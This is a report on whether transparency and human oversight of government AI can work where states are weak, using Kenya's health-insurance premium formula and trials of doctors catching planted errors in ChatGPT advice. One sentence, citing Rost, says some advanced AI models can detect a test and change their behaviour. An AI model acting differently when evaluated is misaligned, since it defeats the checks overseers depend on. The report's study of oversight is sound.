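# Can transparency and human oversight of AI work where the state is weak?

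## What transparency and human oversight mean, and what a weak state lacks

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who receives a benefit, what a household pays for a service and whom an inspector visits. Laws and ethical codes for these uses commonly include two safeguards. Transparency lets people find out what a system does, and human oversight lets people correct, overrule or stop it. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, endorsed both in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini, 2026) quotes the Recommendation's provision that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and put their case to a staff member who can review and correct it.

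States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, and even a binding law needs people to carry it out. In some countries, regulators have little power over other agencies. In others, few officials understand statistical models, or the government may fall within a year. How much transparency and human oversight are possible in such places depends more on institutions than on the wording of rules.

In Kenya, for example, a household without a salary registers for public health insurance by answering some 30 questions on a phone, often with a volunteer health worker beside them. The questions cover things like what the roof is made of, what kind of toilet the household uses and whether it owns a radio. A formula estimates the household's income from the answers, and the premium is based on that estimate. This description comes from Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with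 least* (2026), an investigation with Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian. It gives the example of a hypothetical couple in rural Murang'a County who live on 11,000 shillings a month, but whose income the formula estimates at 18,500. The legal rate is 2.75% of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). The couple would therefore owe about 509 shillings a month instead of about 303.

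Suppose they want the figure corrected. Several people would have to act:

- The couple must know that they can appeal. K24 Digital's *How to appeal SHA contributions using your phone* gives the steps: dial \*147#, enter a national ID number and choose "Contributions Appeal".
- An official at the Social Health Authority (SHA), which runs the scheme, must open the appeal, consider the couple's circumstances and have permission to enter a different figure.
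- If the formula misjudges thousands of such couples, someone senior must decide to change it, and engineers must then put the change into the software. In February 2025 Kenya's deputy president promised a review of the tool after members of parliament complained, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry* (2025).
- If the agency refuses, a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court must order it to act. Government of Kenya's *The Social Health Insurance (Tribunal Procedure) Rules* (2024) provide for a dispute tribunal, with review and appeal of its decisions.

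On paper, nobody is missing from that list, but the practice is less clear. In January 2025, *Jua Kali Kenyans paying Sh600 to SHA* (Muchangi, 2025) reported that the authority typically did not consider appeals against assessments below 1,000 shillings, when the average assessment was about 600. The authority later said that any member can request a review, according to Bosire in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. It also said that 92% of informal-sector households are assessed at 850 shillings or less. If the threshold Muchangi described still applied, it would shut out all of these households, including the Murang'a couple.

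### Four things to know about a system

*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), a survey of the field for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, found no agreed definition of transparency. For practical purposes, it means disclosing four things: that a system exists, how it works, how well it performs, and why it reached a particular decision. A government can disclose any one of these and withhold the rest.

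The easiest fact to publish about an algorithm is that it exists. Some governments, universities and campaign groups keep public registers of the algorithms that agencies use. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena mapped 83 of these registers and found that 69 gave the systems' names and 68 gave their purposes.

It is harder to explain how a system works, and publishing technical details may not be enough. Kenya printed its premium formula in the official gazette in March 2024, but the text referred only to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators". The list of indicators came out after Africa Uncensored and its partners filed an information request, got no answer and complained to the Ombudsman. Publishing source code can leave similar gaps. Spain released the code of its Covid contact-tracing app in 2020, and some researchers said this was only a first step.

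Performance means error rates, and above all whose cases the system gets wrong. Nayyar and colleagues, working in a UNESCO-backed network of civil-society groups and universities, compared 27 transparency initiatives. They found that data on performance by population group was largely absent and that the initiatives rarely disclosed arrangements for human oversight.

Explaining a particular decision takes more than a general account of the formula or an average error rate. To contest their bill, the Murang'a couple would need to know that, in the reporters' reconstruction, owning a phone added 2,970 shillings to their predicted income and an iron roof took off 1,710. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found no register that recorded whether affected people learn how a system influenced their case. This is weak evidence that nobody receives such explanations, since they belong in a letter or a text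 message rather than a register, but it means an outsider cannot use a register to check whether anyone does.

The four parts serve different people. A household mostly needs the reason, while a regulator deciding whether to suspend a system needs the performance figures. Agencies publish names and purposes most readily. These help a journalist start asking questions but give a household little to use in an appeal.

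### Three levels of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They divide it into monitoring and intervening, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. An official who reads every output but may not change any of them is only monitoring. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

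In public administration, oversight operates at three levels. An official reviews single decisions and can reverse them. The agency monitors results across many decisions and can change the system or switch it off. A body outside the agency, such as a court, an ombudsman, a regulator or a parliament, can compel the agency to change what it does.

These levels fairly closely follow the three layers in Gaube and colleagues' framework, which are real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The difference is that their example of compliance oversight is an officer inside a hospital, with regulators and government as part of the wider surroundings. An in-house officer offers little protection in a state agency. SHA collects the premiums that its own formula sets, so it loses revenue whenever it corrects an overcharge. Someone who does not answer to the agency must be able to insist on corrections.

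No level can replace another. A clerk who lowers one household's bill does not change the formula for the next household. A court can order a new formula, but it depends on the agency's staff to write one. A law may also grant a formal oversight right (an entitlement to information, human review, appeal or inspection) in a country where nobody can enforce it. Such a country lacks enforcement capacity, meaning the authority, money, staff and independence that a body needs to make others comply.

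### Authority, skill and stability

"Weak state" is a loose term for three separate deficits, and each damages oversight in a different place.

A lack of authority mainly makes outside oversight ineffective. The regulator may have no legal power over the ministry, or may have that power but lack the independence to use it. Agencies can then ignore information requests without consequence, and transparency is limited to what they choose to disclose. According to Nayyar and colleagues, the authorities that supervise data protection and access to information, where they exist at all, often lack both a specific mandate to monitor the state's use of AI and the resources to do so.

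Where skills are scarce, documents may be public and powers intact, but too few people can use them. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals in Kenya, told Africa Uncensored that the gazetted formula "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian". The shortage also weakens the agency's control of its own system. Stankovich, Behrens and Burchell (2023) interviewed experts in eight countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean for the development contractor DAI. Their paper, *Toward Meaningful Transparency and Accountability of AI Algorithms in Public Service Delivery*, reports that most government institutions buy or license ready-made systems and often cannot assess a vendor's proposal beyond comparing its cost. Such an agency would struggle to notice a failing model, let alone repair it. Frontline workers can also lack the skills they need. Maritim, Mbau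 and colleagues, in *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, studied an earlier Kenyan programme that enrolled poor households for free care. Its reliance on under-resourced community health workers contributed to mistrust and to exclusion errors, in which people who qualify for help do not get it.

Instability can interrupt oversight before it is finished. An appeal may take months and an audit longer, and both need records, budgets and office-holders that remain in place throughout. Oversight can lapse even in a functioning state. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena recount that Colombia's public dashboard for monitoring AI ethics went offline in May 2023 because the government had not renewed a software licence. A war or a change of regime can do far more damage, because the reviewing official, the agency's data and the court may all disappear together or come under the control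 of people whom the household has good reason to avoid.

A country can have one of these weaknesses without the others. In Kenya, outside bodies have shown some authority over the agency. The Ombudsman got it to release the list of indicators. *Court declares controversial SHA 2pc health levy unconstitutional* (Gitonga) reports that in November 2026 a court struck down a 2% levy connected with SHA because the government had imposed it without involving the public. Cancelling a fee on procedural grounds is much easier than judging a statistical model, so the ruling offers only limited reassurance to a household charged the wrong premium. Kenya also has skilled critics. Its visible weaknesses are in the review of individual cases and the agency's readiness to change its formula. Another country might have excellent statisticians but no regulator independent enough to publish their findings,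 or it might have good laws and staff but lose them in a coup.

The distinction matters for remedies because training courses do nothing for a regulator that has no mandate, and a new mandate does little for one that has no engineers. Stankovich and colleagues argue that algorithmic decisions expose high- and low-income countries to similar harms, and that the extent of the damage depends in large part on legal safeguards and accountability structures.

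### Sums, mostly, and few chatbots

Most of the systems in the evidence are simple statistical models. Kenya's is a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income from traits such as its roof and its possessions. The formula gives each of the household's answers a value and adds the values up, "like a receipt", as Africa Uncensored puts it. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) calls this AI because machine learning produces the prediction. UNESCO's Recommendation deliberately avoids a single definition of AI, but its working description covers models that learn from data and produce predictions or decisions. That is broad enough to include such a formula, though a stricter definition might not.

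The label makes very little difference to the couple in Murang'a. They see a list of questions and then the amount they must pay. The arithmetic would fit on a sheet of paper, but they still can't tell which answer raised their bill unless someone tells them, and they can't lower it unless someone with the power to do so agrees. They would need the same explanation and the same agreement if a chatbot had produced the number.

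The type of model matters much more to an auditor. Reporters could rebuild and test the Kenyan formula from the list of indicators and a government household survey. Nobody could reconstruct a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, from a ten-page description. Gaube and colleagues add that where many AI components interact, a human may be unable to oversee them in real time. Findings about simple models therefore probably overstate how easily complicated ones can be checked, at least on the technical side.

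### What kinds of evidence exist, and which cases become known

No single study tests whether oversight of AI works in weak states, so answering the question requires several kinds of evidence, each with a gap that another partly fills. Theory can explain why oversight should depend on institutions, but it cannot be used to estimate how often those institutions fail. Experiments on human overseers come closest to isolating a cause, since researchers can plant errors and count how many people catch them. However, the participants do not risk angering a minister. Field trials of audits and disclosure test officials in their actual jobs, but the trials may involve road budgets or clinics, so applying their results to algorithms requires inference.

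A technical audit compares a system's outputs with known facts and can show whom its mistakes harm, but not whether anyone later corrected them. Studies of poverty-targeting systems come closer to showing this, because they follow programmes in use and the people those programmes miss. Court judgments and statutes show which rights exist and occasionally that someone has enforced one. Capacity surveys count staff, budgets and mandates, which oversight requires but which do not prove that it happens. For wars and changes of regime, there is little evidence beyond case reports, which can establish that something happened but reveal almost nothing about how often.

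This evidence overrepresents failures. When an official quietly corrects a premium, no journalist reports it and no judge rules on it, so the number of scandals cannot show how often oversight fails. People also tend to read ambiguous facts pessimistically. For example, according to figures cited by allAfrica, SHA had 16.81 million principal members in March 2026 but 4.78 million active contributors. The formula did not necessarily cause this gap. Muchangi notes that the previous scheme charged informal workers a flat 500 shillings and used no such formula, yet 80% of the members due to pay that fee could not keep up monthly payments.

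A second selection effect works in the opposite direction. The Kenyan case became known because the country has an information law, an ombudsman whom the agency had to obey, usable survey data and a free press. Without these, the same formula could overcharge the same people without anyone noticing. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found registers in the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania but none in Africa; 37 of the 75 active ones were in the United States. Nayyar and colleagues likewise describe public-sector AI in Africa, the Arab States, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean as less systematically documented. The known cases therefore lean towards countries where things go wrong and someone can find out, and the most fragile states are probably underrepresented.

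Better counting would help with both problems. As Bosire reports it, SHA's defence of its system includes the share of households in each premium band but not the number of appeals filed, granted or refused. Those three figures would show more about whether oversight works in Kenya than further complaints on social media would.

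## The theory: why oversight depends on institutions

### What an overseer needs

Suppose the Murang'a couple's appeal does reach an official. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what that person would need in order to be of any use. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive four conditions from it:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant change to the system or its effects.
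- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight.

An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to the degree the job requires. Sterz and colleagues treat the first three as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has the right intentions. On this account, an official who had no power to prevent a mistake, or no way of knowing about it, is not responsible for it, even if the job description assigns that responsibility.

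An overseer without authority lacks causal power over the system. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence a system. Examples are a broken stop button and an action that the overseer's workplace ignores by default. If Kenya's health authority did turn away appeals against small assessments, its reviewing officials had only a pseudo-option in those cases.

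Where skills are scarce, overseers lack epistemic access, though they don't need to be statisticians. To fix one bill, an official needs to know roughly what the couple earn and which answer pushed the estimate up. The village health worker probably knows the couple's income better than anyone at headquarters, but has no power to change the figure. The people who know the facts often can't change the decision, and a badly run agency may have no working way to get that information to those who can.

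Instability is harder to classify. The paper's examples of lost self-control are mostly physical or mental, such as exhaustion, intoxication, or a job so dull that attention drifts. An office with three clerks and thousands of appeals would have similar effects. But Sterz and colleagues also separate pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. On that reading, an official who expects to lose their job, or worse, for reversing a decision that a minister likes still has the power to act and merely lacks the will. This seems a harsh way to describe someone facing prison, and it would point to the wrong remedy, since this official needs protection from dismissal or arrest.

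An overseer's intentions can also fail even when no one threatens the overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duty to pick the best candidates may conflict with the duty to guard against unfairness. Kenya's health authority has a similar conflict when it reviews its own premiums. Making overseers answer for their decisions may help, but it can also backfire. If officials must file a report after each override and expect to have trouble justifying their decision, it is easier for them not to override.

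Where these conditions are missing, oversight can become merely symbolic. Gaube and colleagues point out that blame for failures can then shift from designers and organisations to the individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. They add that regulators have trouble testing whether oversight meets legal requirements, because the criteria are hard to measure. A regulator with few staff would be tempted to count reviewers and training certificates instead.

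### When a safeguard makes a bad system acceptable

Symbolic oversight wastes salaries, and *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that it also worsens governments' choices about which systems to buy. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require that an official keep discretion over the final decision, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human oversight without defining it.

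Green argues that people are mostly poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A rule that relies on people to catch errors therefore gives false reassurance and lets agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to defend on their merits. It also gives senior people someone to blame. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work rather than the software. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a tool that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

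Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the output as only a "second opinion" for a human to review. This let the agency take credit for the algorithm's accuracy and shift responsibility to its staff when anyone questioned the results.

Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a person's judgment at the moment when the algorithm produces a particular result. The criticism therefore applies to the clerk and not to the ombudsman or the court. If a particular office could show that its reviewers catch most errors, the reassurance that oversight offers would be largely deserved. Green would still object to some systems, since accurate surveillance may be as unjust as inaccurate surveillance, but that objection is to the system's purpose. The evidence that oversight rules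 make it easier for agencies to use bad systems consists of individual cases. Showing how many of these systems agencies would have dropped without such a rule would require a comparison with places that don't have one.

The European Union has kept the human overseer and tried to make oversight more likely to work. Its AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and obliges providers to enable awareness of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, has separately proposed a more thorough approach, designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Voters can safely trust a government partly because elections, courts and divided powers are designed on the assumption that it might misbehave.

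Laux proposes six principles for human oversight. Agencies should justify both the system and its oversight with evidence. Auditors should serve limited terms so that they do not grow close to the companies they check. Several people should make decisions together, and no single institution should hold all the power. People should be able to appeal and sue, and the oversight itself should be open to scrutiny. The principles can conflict, because auditors take their experience with them when their terms end. Laux expects all the applicable principles to improve incentives but is less sure that they improve competence.

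That difference matters in a weak state, because institutional distrust suits a country whose officials are capable but whom people don't trust, and helps much less where officials are honest but few. Some of it also depends on independent courts and rival agencies, which a weak state lacks. The simpler parts, such as having three people approve an override and publish their reasons, could work almost anywhere with enough staff to do it.

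### A chain of five steps

Even an excellent overseer only helps people whose cases arrive. For a wrong decision to end in a correction, five things usually have to happen:

1. Notice: the household learns that a system produced the decision and that it can object.
2. Disclosure: it obtains the reason and the data behind the decision.
3. Understanding: the household, or someone helping it, recognises the mistake.
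4. An order: somebody with authority rules that the agency must correct it.
5. Compliance: the agency does so.

In a hypothetical country, a formula overcharges 1,000 households. If each of the five steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the share of errors corrected is *p*⁵. The table shows how many households could still get a correction after each step.

| After this step | 0.8 per step | 0.5 per step |
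|---|---|---|
| Notice | 800 | 500 |
| Disclosure | 640 | 250 |
| Understanding | 512 | 125 |
| An order | 410 | 63 |
| Compliance | 328 | 31 |

When each step succeeds 80% of the time, the system corrects only about a third of errors. At 50%, it corrects about 3%. This can happen in the second country even if no official there behaves scandalously.

The arithmetic also helps show where to spend money. With every step at 0.5, a perfect notice campaign would double the number of corrections from 31 to 63, while raising all five steps to 0.6 would bring it to 78. If one step is much weaker than the others, it deserves nearly all the attention. Suppose the first four steps succeed 90% of the time but the agency obeys only 10% of orders, which yields 66 corrections. Raising notice from 0.9 to 1 would add seven, while raising compliance from 0.1 to 0.2 would add another 66.

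In practice, however, the steps are not independent, and assuming that they are can cause large errors. Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is the chance of success among people who have already passed the earlier steps. Suppose half of the 1,000 households are well connected and pass each step with probability 0.9, while the other half are poor and isolated and pass with probability 0.1. The average across all households is still 0.5, but the country now corrects about 295 errors instead of 31, almost all of them for connected households. An isolated household has a one in 100,000 chance of getting its error corrected. The simple model can therefore greatly underestimate the total number of corrections while overestimating the chances of poor and isolated households.

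Several steps can also fail together from a single cause. If the same ministry writes the notices, holds the data and appoints the appeal panel, a hostile minister can quickly disable all three.

Some corrections don't need every step in the chain. If an ombudsman inspects the formula without waiting for a complaint, or a court orders refunds for everyone, the individual household doesn't need the first three steps. In the country where each step works half the time, such a body would need only an order and compliance, and would correct 25% of errors instead of 3%. One strong institution can thus make up for several weak ones, but not for an agency that ignores it. When every route ends with the same agency, the share of errors corrected can't exceed that agency's rate of compliance, however many appeal bodies are added.

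The model leaves out some things that matter. An agency that fears a court may check its formula before launch, and the errors this prevents never enter the chain. A refund that arrives after two years may be worth little to a household that went without medicine. Reviewers also sometimes overturn correct decisions, so a high rate of successful appeals isn't proof of good oversight. The chain is still useful as a rough guide to why formal oversight rights achieve so little where institutions are weak, but a forecast for any real country would need measured rates for each step, among rich and poor people separately.

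### Why publication may change nothing

Transparency covers the first two steps and, if officials write clearly, helps with the third. The political scientist Jonathan Fox has long questioned the assumption that the other steps follow. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), he argues that publicity works through shame, and that some officials are shameless. Fox distinguishes "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution really behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which offers information that is nominal or unreliable. He also distinguishes "soft" accountability, where an institution has to answer for its actions, from "hard" accountability, where someone can punish it or demand compensation.

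The Kenyan premium formula fits the scheme rather well. The gazette notice was opaque, and the list the Ombudsman extracted was much clearer. The authority's public defence of its system was soft accountability, but explaining the system doesn't by itself lower anyone's premium.

Fox, in *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, looks for missing links between disclosure and its supposed results. One is an audience able to use what an agency discloses. *Transparent to whom* (2018) is entirely about this link, and concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. A household with a sick child is unlikely to be that audience. Journalists, statisticians and lawyers might be, if the country has them and they are free to work.

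Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits to the idea that seeing inside a system lets people govern it. Several apply especially where the state is weak. Revealing abuses that nobody can stop may breed cynicism. An agency can bury the important page under thousands of unimportant ones. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret information, and it can expose vulnerable people to authorities who wish them harm. A public list of aid recipients and their addresses would make a system easier to check, but it might also help a militia target them.

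Disclosure is still necessary, because the later steps of oversight cannot begin without information. The political scientist Mark Bovens gives three conditions for accountability: information about conduct, a body to which someone must justify it, and the power to impose consequences. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies these conditions to the risk-scoring tools that American courts use in sentencing. Rost argues that anyone with statistical training could assess these simple tools, but trade secrecy blocks access and no institution has to audit them. Most of the formulas that sort poor households are similarly simple. Rost thinks disclosure is no longer an adequate remedy for the most advanced AI models, some of which can detect a test and change their behaviour.

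### Offices that exist on paper

Governments can try to create the institutions they lack, but development scholars argue that such efforts often disappoint. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) asks how countries can spend decades on administrative reform and acquire so little ability to administer. Part of the answer it gives is "isomorphic mimicry", in which governments adopt the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere, and the forms hide a continuing lack of function. In a book chapter on the same theme, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe this as "looks like" taking the place of "does".

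They pair this with "premature load bearing", in which reformers place unrealistic demands on a young organisation and the strain undermines its chance to learn, its legitimacy and its political support. A new data-protection office with a dozen staff and a legal duty to inspect every government algorithm would be at risk of this. It can approve everything or fall hopelessly behind, and either way people will conclude that inspection is a sham.

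Outsiders make this worse when they reward appearances. Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* describes development agencies as strongly inclined to encourage the right policies and organisation charts, partly because donors find it easier to count inputs and reforms than to measure whether anything works. Foreign models strongly influence AI law too. Deasey-Weinstein, who works on AI strategy for the Cayman Islands, observes in *When the framework doesn't fit* that most countries look first to the EU's AI Act, a law built for states with dedicated regulators.

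Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* reports that the Responsible AI Office in Rwanda's 2023 policy had yet to open, and that the ethics council in Indonesia's 2020 strategy did not exist. These examples suggest that governments may be engaging in mimicry with AI, but they are not quite mimicry in the full sense. A fuller example would be an office that has a website, a director and an annual report but has never made a ministry change anything. That failure is much harder to spot than an office that has not opened.

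An institution may also be unfinished because it is young. Zimbabwe launched an AI strategy in March 2026 with legislation and enforcement still to come. African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute* calls this "not a failure" and gives the country about eighteen months to show whether the strategy is a foundation or only a statement of intent. *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* (Ugwumba, 2026) instead faults the concept around which Zimbabwe, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda all organise their AI governance. It argues that "development" cannot do a regulator's work and is open to capture by the interests it should restrain. Both diagnoses fit a strategy that has just been launched. Telling which is right would require a record of orders given and obeyed, which takes years to build up.

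### Does opacity entrench inequality?

Critics of opaque systems often say that they deepen inequality where regulation is thin. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The system's errors fall disproportionately on poor people.
2. Poor people are the least able to contest them.
3. Errors that nobody contests persist, and feed into later decisions.

If all three hold, poor households suffer more mistakes, get fewer of them corrected and carry the consequences from one decision to the next.

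Whether the first premise holds depends on the system and on what counts as an error. A general reason to expect it to hold for income formulas is that they tend to pull estimates towards the middle, so they predict too high an income for the poorest and too low an income for the richest. Where the estimate sets a fee, as in Kenya, the poorest then overpay. But the errors still have to be measured in each case.

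The second is the safest. Green notes that a right to human review depends on the injured person requesting it, and that many people lack the means or knowledge to do so. In the country of connected and isolated households, a disadvantage repeated at five steps becomes almost total exclusion.

The third premise contains two claims that are often confused. The first is that an error persists if the wrong figure stays in a register, and spreads if other programmes consult that register. This requires only a shared database. The second is that a model learns to repeat its own mistakes, which happens only if engineers retrain it on its past decisions. A formula that statisticians refit every few years to a new household survey does not do this. So the stronger version of the argument, in which errors reinforce themselves, applies only to some systems.

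The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because saying that a system entrenches inequality implies a comparison, and what the system replaced may have been worse. This is the strongest reply to the argument. Before the formula, a local official often decided who was poor, and may have favoured relatives, taken bribes or rewarded the party's voters. A formula that counts radios can't be bribed. Green, a critic of these systems, grants that wanting to curb biased or arbitrary officials is a serious motive for adopting them, and cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants.

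The reply also applies to human oversight, because the power to overrule the formula is a form of discretion. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often override recommendations to release defendants, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Where officials sell favours, they could also sell overrides, so more human oversight might mean more corruption.

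Defenders of the inequality argument reply that a formula still leaves room for discretion, since someone has to enter the number of radios, decide which villages to register first and set the cut-off. They also argue that a biased formula harms the whole country at once, not just one village as a biased chief would, and that villagers at least know who the chief is.

We should judge a system by the number of errors left after people have had a chance to complain. Suppose a chief wrongly leaves out 300 of 1,000 poor families and a formula leaves out only 200. If neighbours can shame the chief into fixing half of the mistakes, 150 remain. If complaints about the formula must pass through the five-step chain, with a 0.5 chance of success at each step, about 194 remain, so the initially more accurate system does more harm. If neighbours can't shame the chief, all 300 remain and the formula is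 better. We can't tell from theory alone which kind of village is typical.

### Four ways to respond

People who accept most of this still disagree about what a government should do. Some would build institutions first and automate later. The chain supports this approach, because disclosure doesn't help when orders are ignored, and the warning about premature load supports it too. But in the working-paper version of their study, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) estimate that countries like Haiti or Liberia will need many decades to reach even India's moderate capability. Waiting until then to automate would amount to a ban and would leave poor households with the officials they have now.

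Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it must justify doing so in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win public approval. An untrustworthy algorithm for a decision that needs individual judgment would be rejected regardless of its safeguards. This is attractive for a poor state because one good review can prevent errors that thousands of appeals would miss. In the invented country with every step at 0.5, halving the 1,000 errors before launch leaves 484 uncorrected. To do as well through appeals alone, the country would have to raise each of the five steps from 0.5 to nearly 0.9. But a small team must still be able to refuse a minister, and the written justification can become a formality if a consultant writes it in a week and nobody reads it.

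A third camp relies on courts, journalists and campaigners outside the executive, who can act without waiting for the agency to reform itself. They can also bypass the early steps of the chain for many households at once. Their reach is uneven because they take up the cases that make a story or a lawsuit, and they still depend on the agency to comply. Donors can't simply create them either. A memo published by the Transparency Initiative (2017) warns that movements created from outside risk becoming mimicry themselves, "astroturf" in place of real local organisations. It suggests that foreigners do more good by opening up information their own governments control.

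The last position is to accept an imperfect system if it is better than the alternative. This accounts for corrupt officials and does not make hungry families wait for a better civil service. But it requires more evidence than its supporters sometimes admit. Somebody has to measure the errors of both the old and new arrangements and check who bears them, because a system can improve average results while making things worse for the very poorest. Green adds that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, since there are other ways to reform an office. Comparing the formula only with a ministry's most corrupt chiefs is therefore too easy a test.

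## Experiments on whether people catch an AI system's errors

Most oversight rules rely on a person to notice when an AI system's output is wrong before the final decision is made. Researchers can test whether people do this by planting errors in the system's advice and counting how many they miss. The participants are often doctors, partly because other doctors can judge their answers. Several of these studies come from Pakistan, Kenya and India, where specialists are scarce and supervision is often limited.

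### Trained doctors and planted mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that a team in Lahore ran with 44 Pakistani physicians between June and August 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included practice in critically evaluating a chatbot's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases from short written descriptions, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. The team put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen doctors, and left the recommendations for the other 22 unchanged. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

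Doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the doctors' top-ranked diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half the advice that the second group saw was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three vignettes with sound advice, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, and the rest could hardly have been misled by it. So doctors were still prone to relying on wrong advice after a course that covered this mistake. The trial can't show how much the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

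*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial by the same team, which had a comparison group without AI. Among 58 doctors with AI training, those who could use the model scored 71.4% on the exercise, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Even partly flawed advice may therefore be better than none, although the two trials had different participants and perhaps different vignettes.

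The model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so on average the doctors made its answers worse. But according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the team is based, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. They are the best argument for keeping a doctor in charge, but only if the doctor can recognize them.

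*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, and this time everyone faced three planted errors. One group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation on the screen. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be trivial or quite large. The trial can't show which cue helped, because the group saw both, or how much of the harm from the errors the cues undid, because there was no error-free group for comparison.

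According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the traffic light depends on three language models, each of which rates its confidence in the recommendation. The light turns red if their average rating falls below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only if all three report complete confidence. The models therefore do much of the error detection, and the doctor checks more carefully where their confidence is low. This is a sensible use of a doctor's attention, but it fails when all the models miss the same error. It would also be difficult to copy in a benefits office. To produce such a light for a household's premium, the agency would need a second, independent estimate of the household's income, and if it had a good one, it could have used that to set the premium.

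### When the software checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, instead used AI to check people's work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes in the background and comments whenever they finish an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

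Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda arrived at this design. In the first version, clinicians had to ask for advice. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An official who has already told a family what it owes would probably find it awkward to change the amount.

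The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed visit records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

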